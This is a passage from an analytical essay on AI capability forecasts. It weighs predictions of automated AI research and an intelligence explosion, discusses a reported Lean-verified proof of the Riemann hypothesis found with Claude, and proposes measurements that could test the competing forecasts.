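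The difference between Anthropic's and DeepMind's results is hard to explain by the kind of task alone, since both relied on capability indexes. The indexes may include different tests, and the companies may use AI differently. Neither result distinguishes between what models learned from pass/fail verdicts and the effects of better data, better software and human decisions.

### Three forecasts

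Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed position in November. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Much of this forecast rests on tasks with clear verdicts. Patel was impressed by how quickly AI went from school competitions to major open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which an OpenAI model solved in 88 hours. Ord replied that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, while an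 AI company can profit from any change that makes training work better, even if no one understands why.

That is a good reason to expect rapid progress where a company can test changes cheaply, but a weaker reason to expect expert ability in every field by 2030. For that to happen, the improved methods must also help with work that has no clear pass/fail result, and the gains must continue as the easier improvements run out.

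In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, while Erdil expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040.

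Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about what happens when computation is fixed and the supply of outside data is roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI systems to use both so much more efficiently that progress accelerates sharply. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that this self-improvement loop would continue for long. Even a system with a perfect verifier might need more experiments than its computers can run, so Erdil's doubt does not depend on the number of bits in a verdict.

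In Cotra's formula, if researchers' work and computation are equally important, ten times as much work with the same computers makes software progress only √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Speeding it up by another factor of 3.2 would take another tenfold increase in work. But if AI work can substitute more easily for experiments, for example by predicting which ones will fail, the same increase in work will have a larger effect. Cotra warns that continued compounding could lead to superintelligence within a year, but treats this as a naive extrapolation.

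### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking example of what AI can do with a strict verifier is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's model.

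The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). People still had to check that the formal statement expressed the right conjecture, but they did not have to follow every step. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and also checked a 76,000-line version.

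Lean let people trust a proof that nobody could have reviewed by hand in a day. But checking only complete proofs could not have guided the search, because every attempt before the successful one would have failed. A system working in Lean can check smaller results along the way, but it still has to choose ones that lead towards the theorem.

Alpöge supplied some of that direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Such guidance can be very valuable even if it contains little information. Specifying one of 1,000 approaches takes only about 10 bits, but if just one of them works, being told which one saves a system from exploring the other 999.

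The proof is strong evidence that a model can do more than repeat solutions from its training data, since no proof existed for it to copy. It does not show whether reinforcement learning created new abilities, because Claude's pretraining, its reinforcement learning, the computation it used during the search, feedback from Lean and Alpöge's guidance could all have contributed. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same guidance, tools and computation, and repeat the comparison on other open problems, because one success or failure could be luck.

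The proof is also not an example of self-improvement with little human input. People had chosen the problem more than 160 years earlier, and finding a proof does not by itself change a model's weights. A developer could train a later model on the new proof, which would supply information with every token. That model might learn methods that its predecessor found only through a long search.

### Measurements that should change a forecast

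METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled would be more informative alongside a comparable estimate for tasks that no program can mark. Researchers could ask successive models to produce the same set of research plans, long reports and software designs, and have experts mark them without knowing which model wrote each one. If the quality of this work also began to improve twice as fast, forecasts of broad progress by 2030 would become more plausible. If it kept improving at the old rate while benchmark scores rose faster, that would support Ord's prediction of narrow gains.

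OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours would be more useful alongside results for tasks that take a person a week or a month. The tasks would need to stay the same across models, and the developer would need to report the length of the training episodes. If a model that had practised only on tasks of a few hours began to finish month-long projects, developers would have less need for the slow verdicts in Newman's example. The wait for verdicts would become a serious limit if success stayed near zero on projects much longer than those in training.

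A company could measure AI's contribution to research by randomly assigning projects to teams with and without its latest models, while giving every team the same computation. METR's experiments with software developers show why this is worth doing and why it is difficult. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A later round suggested some speed-up, but METR (2026) considered it only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. Lower pay had affected who took part, and time was hard to measure when developers ran several AI agents at once. A company running such an experiment would also have to accept slower progress on the projects that went without the latest models.

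A company could test Erdil's doubts by holding the computation for experiments constant while increasing AI work. If software progress kept accelerating for a year or more, the case for an early intelligence explosion would be much stronger. If each tenfold increase in AI work brought a smaller speed-up than the last, computation would be the more likely bottleneck, and a later explosion would be more plausible.

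Ord's estimates of how much computation reinforcement learning needs also require newer data. Companies could publish curves of performance against training computation, for tasks inside and outside the training mix. They would need to hold the pretrained model and the length of its answers fixed, so that neither could account for the gain. A steep curve on the trained tasks and a flat one elsewhere would mean that training had produced a specialized model. If both curves rose steadily over several tenfold increases in computation, Ord would need to revise his predictions about how much computation the gains require and how broadly they extend.
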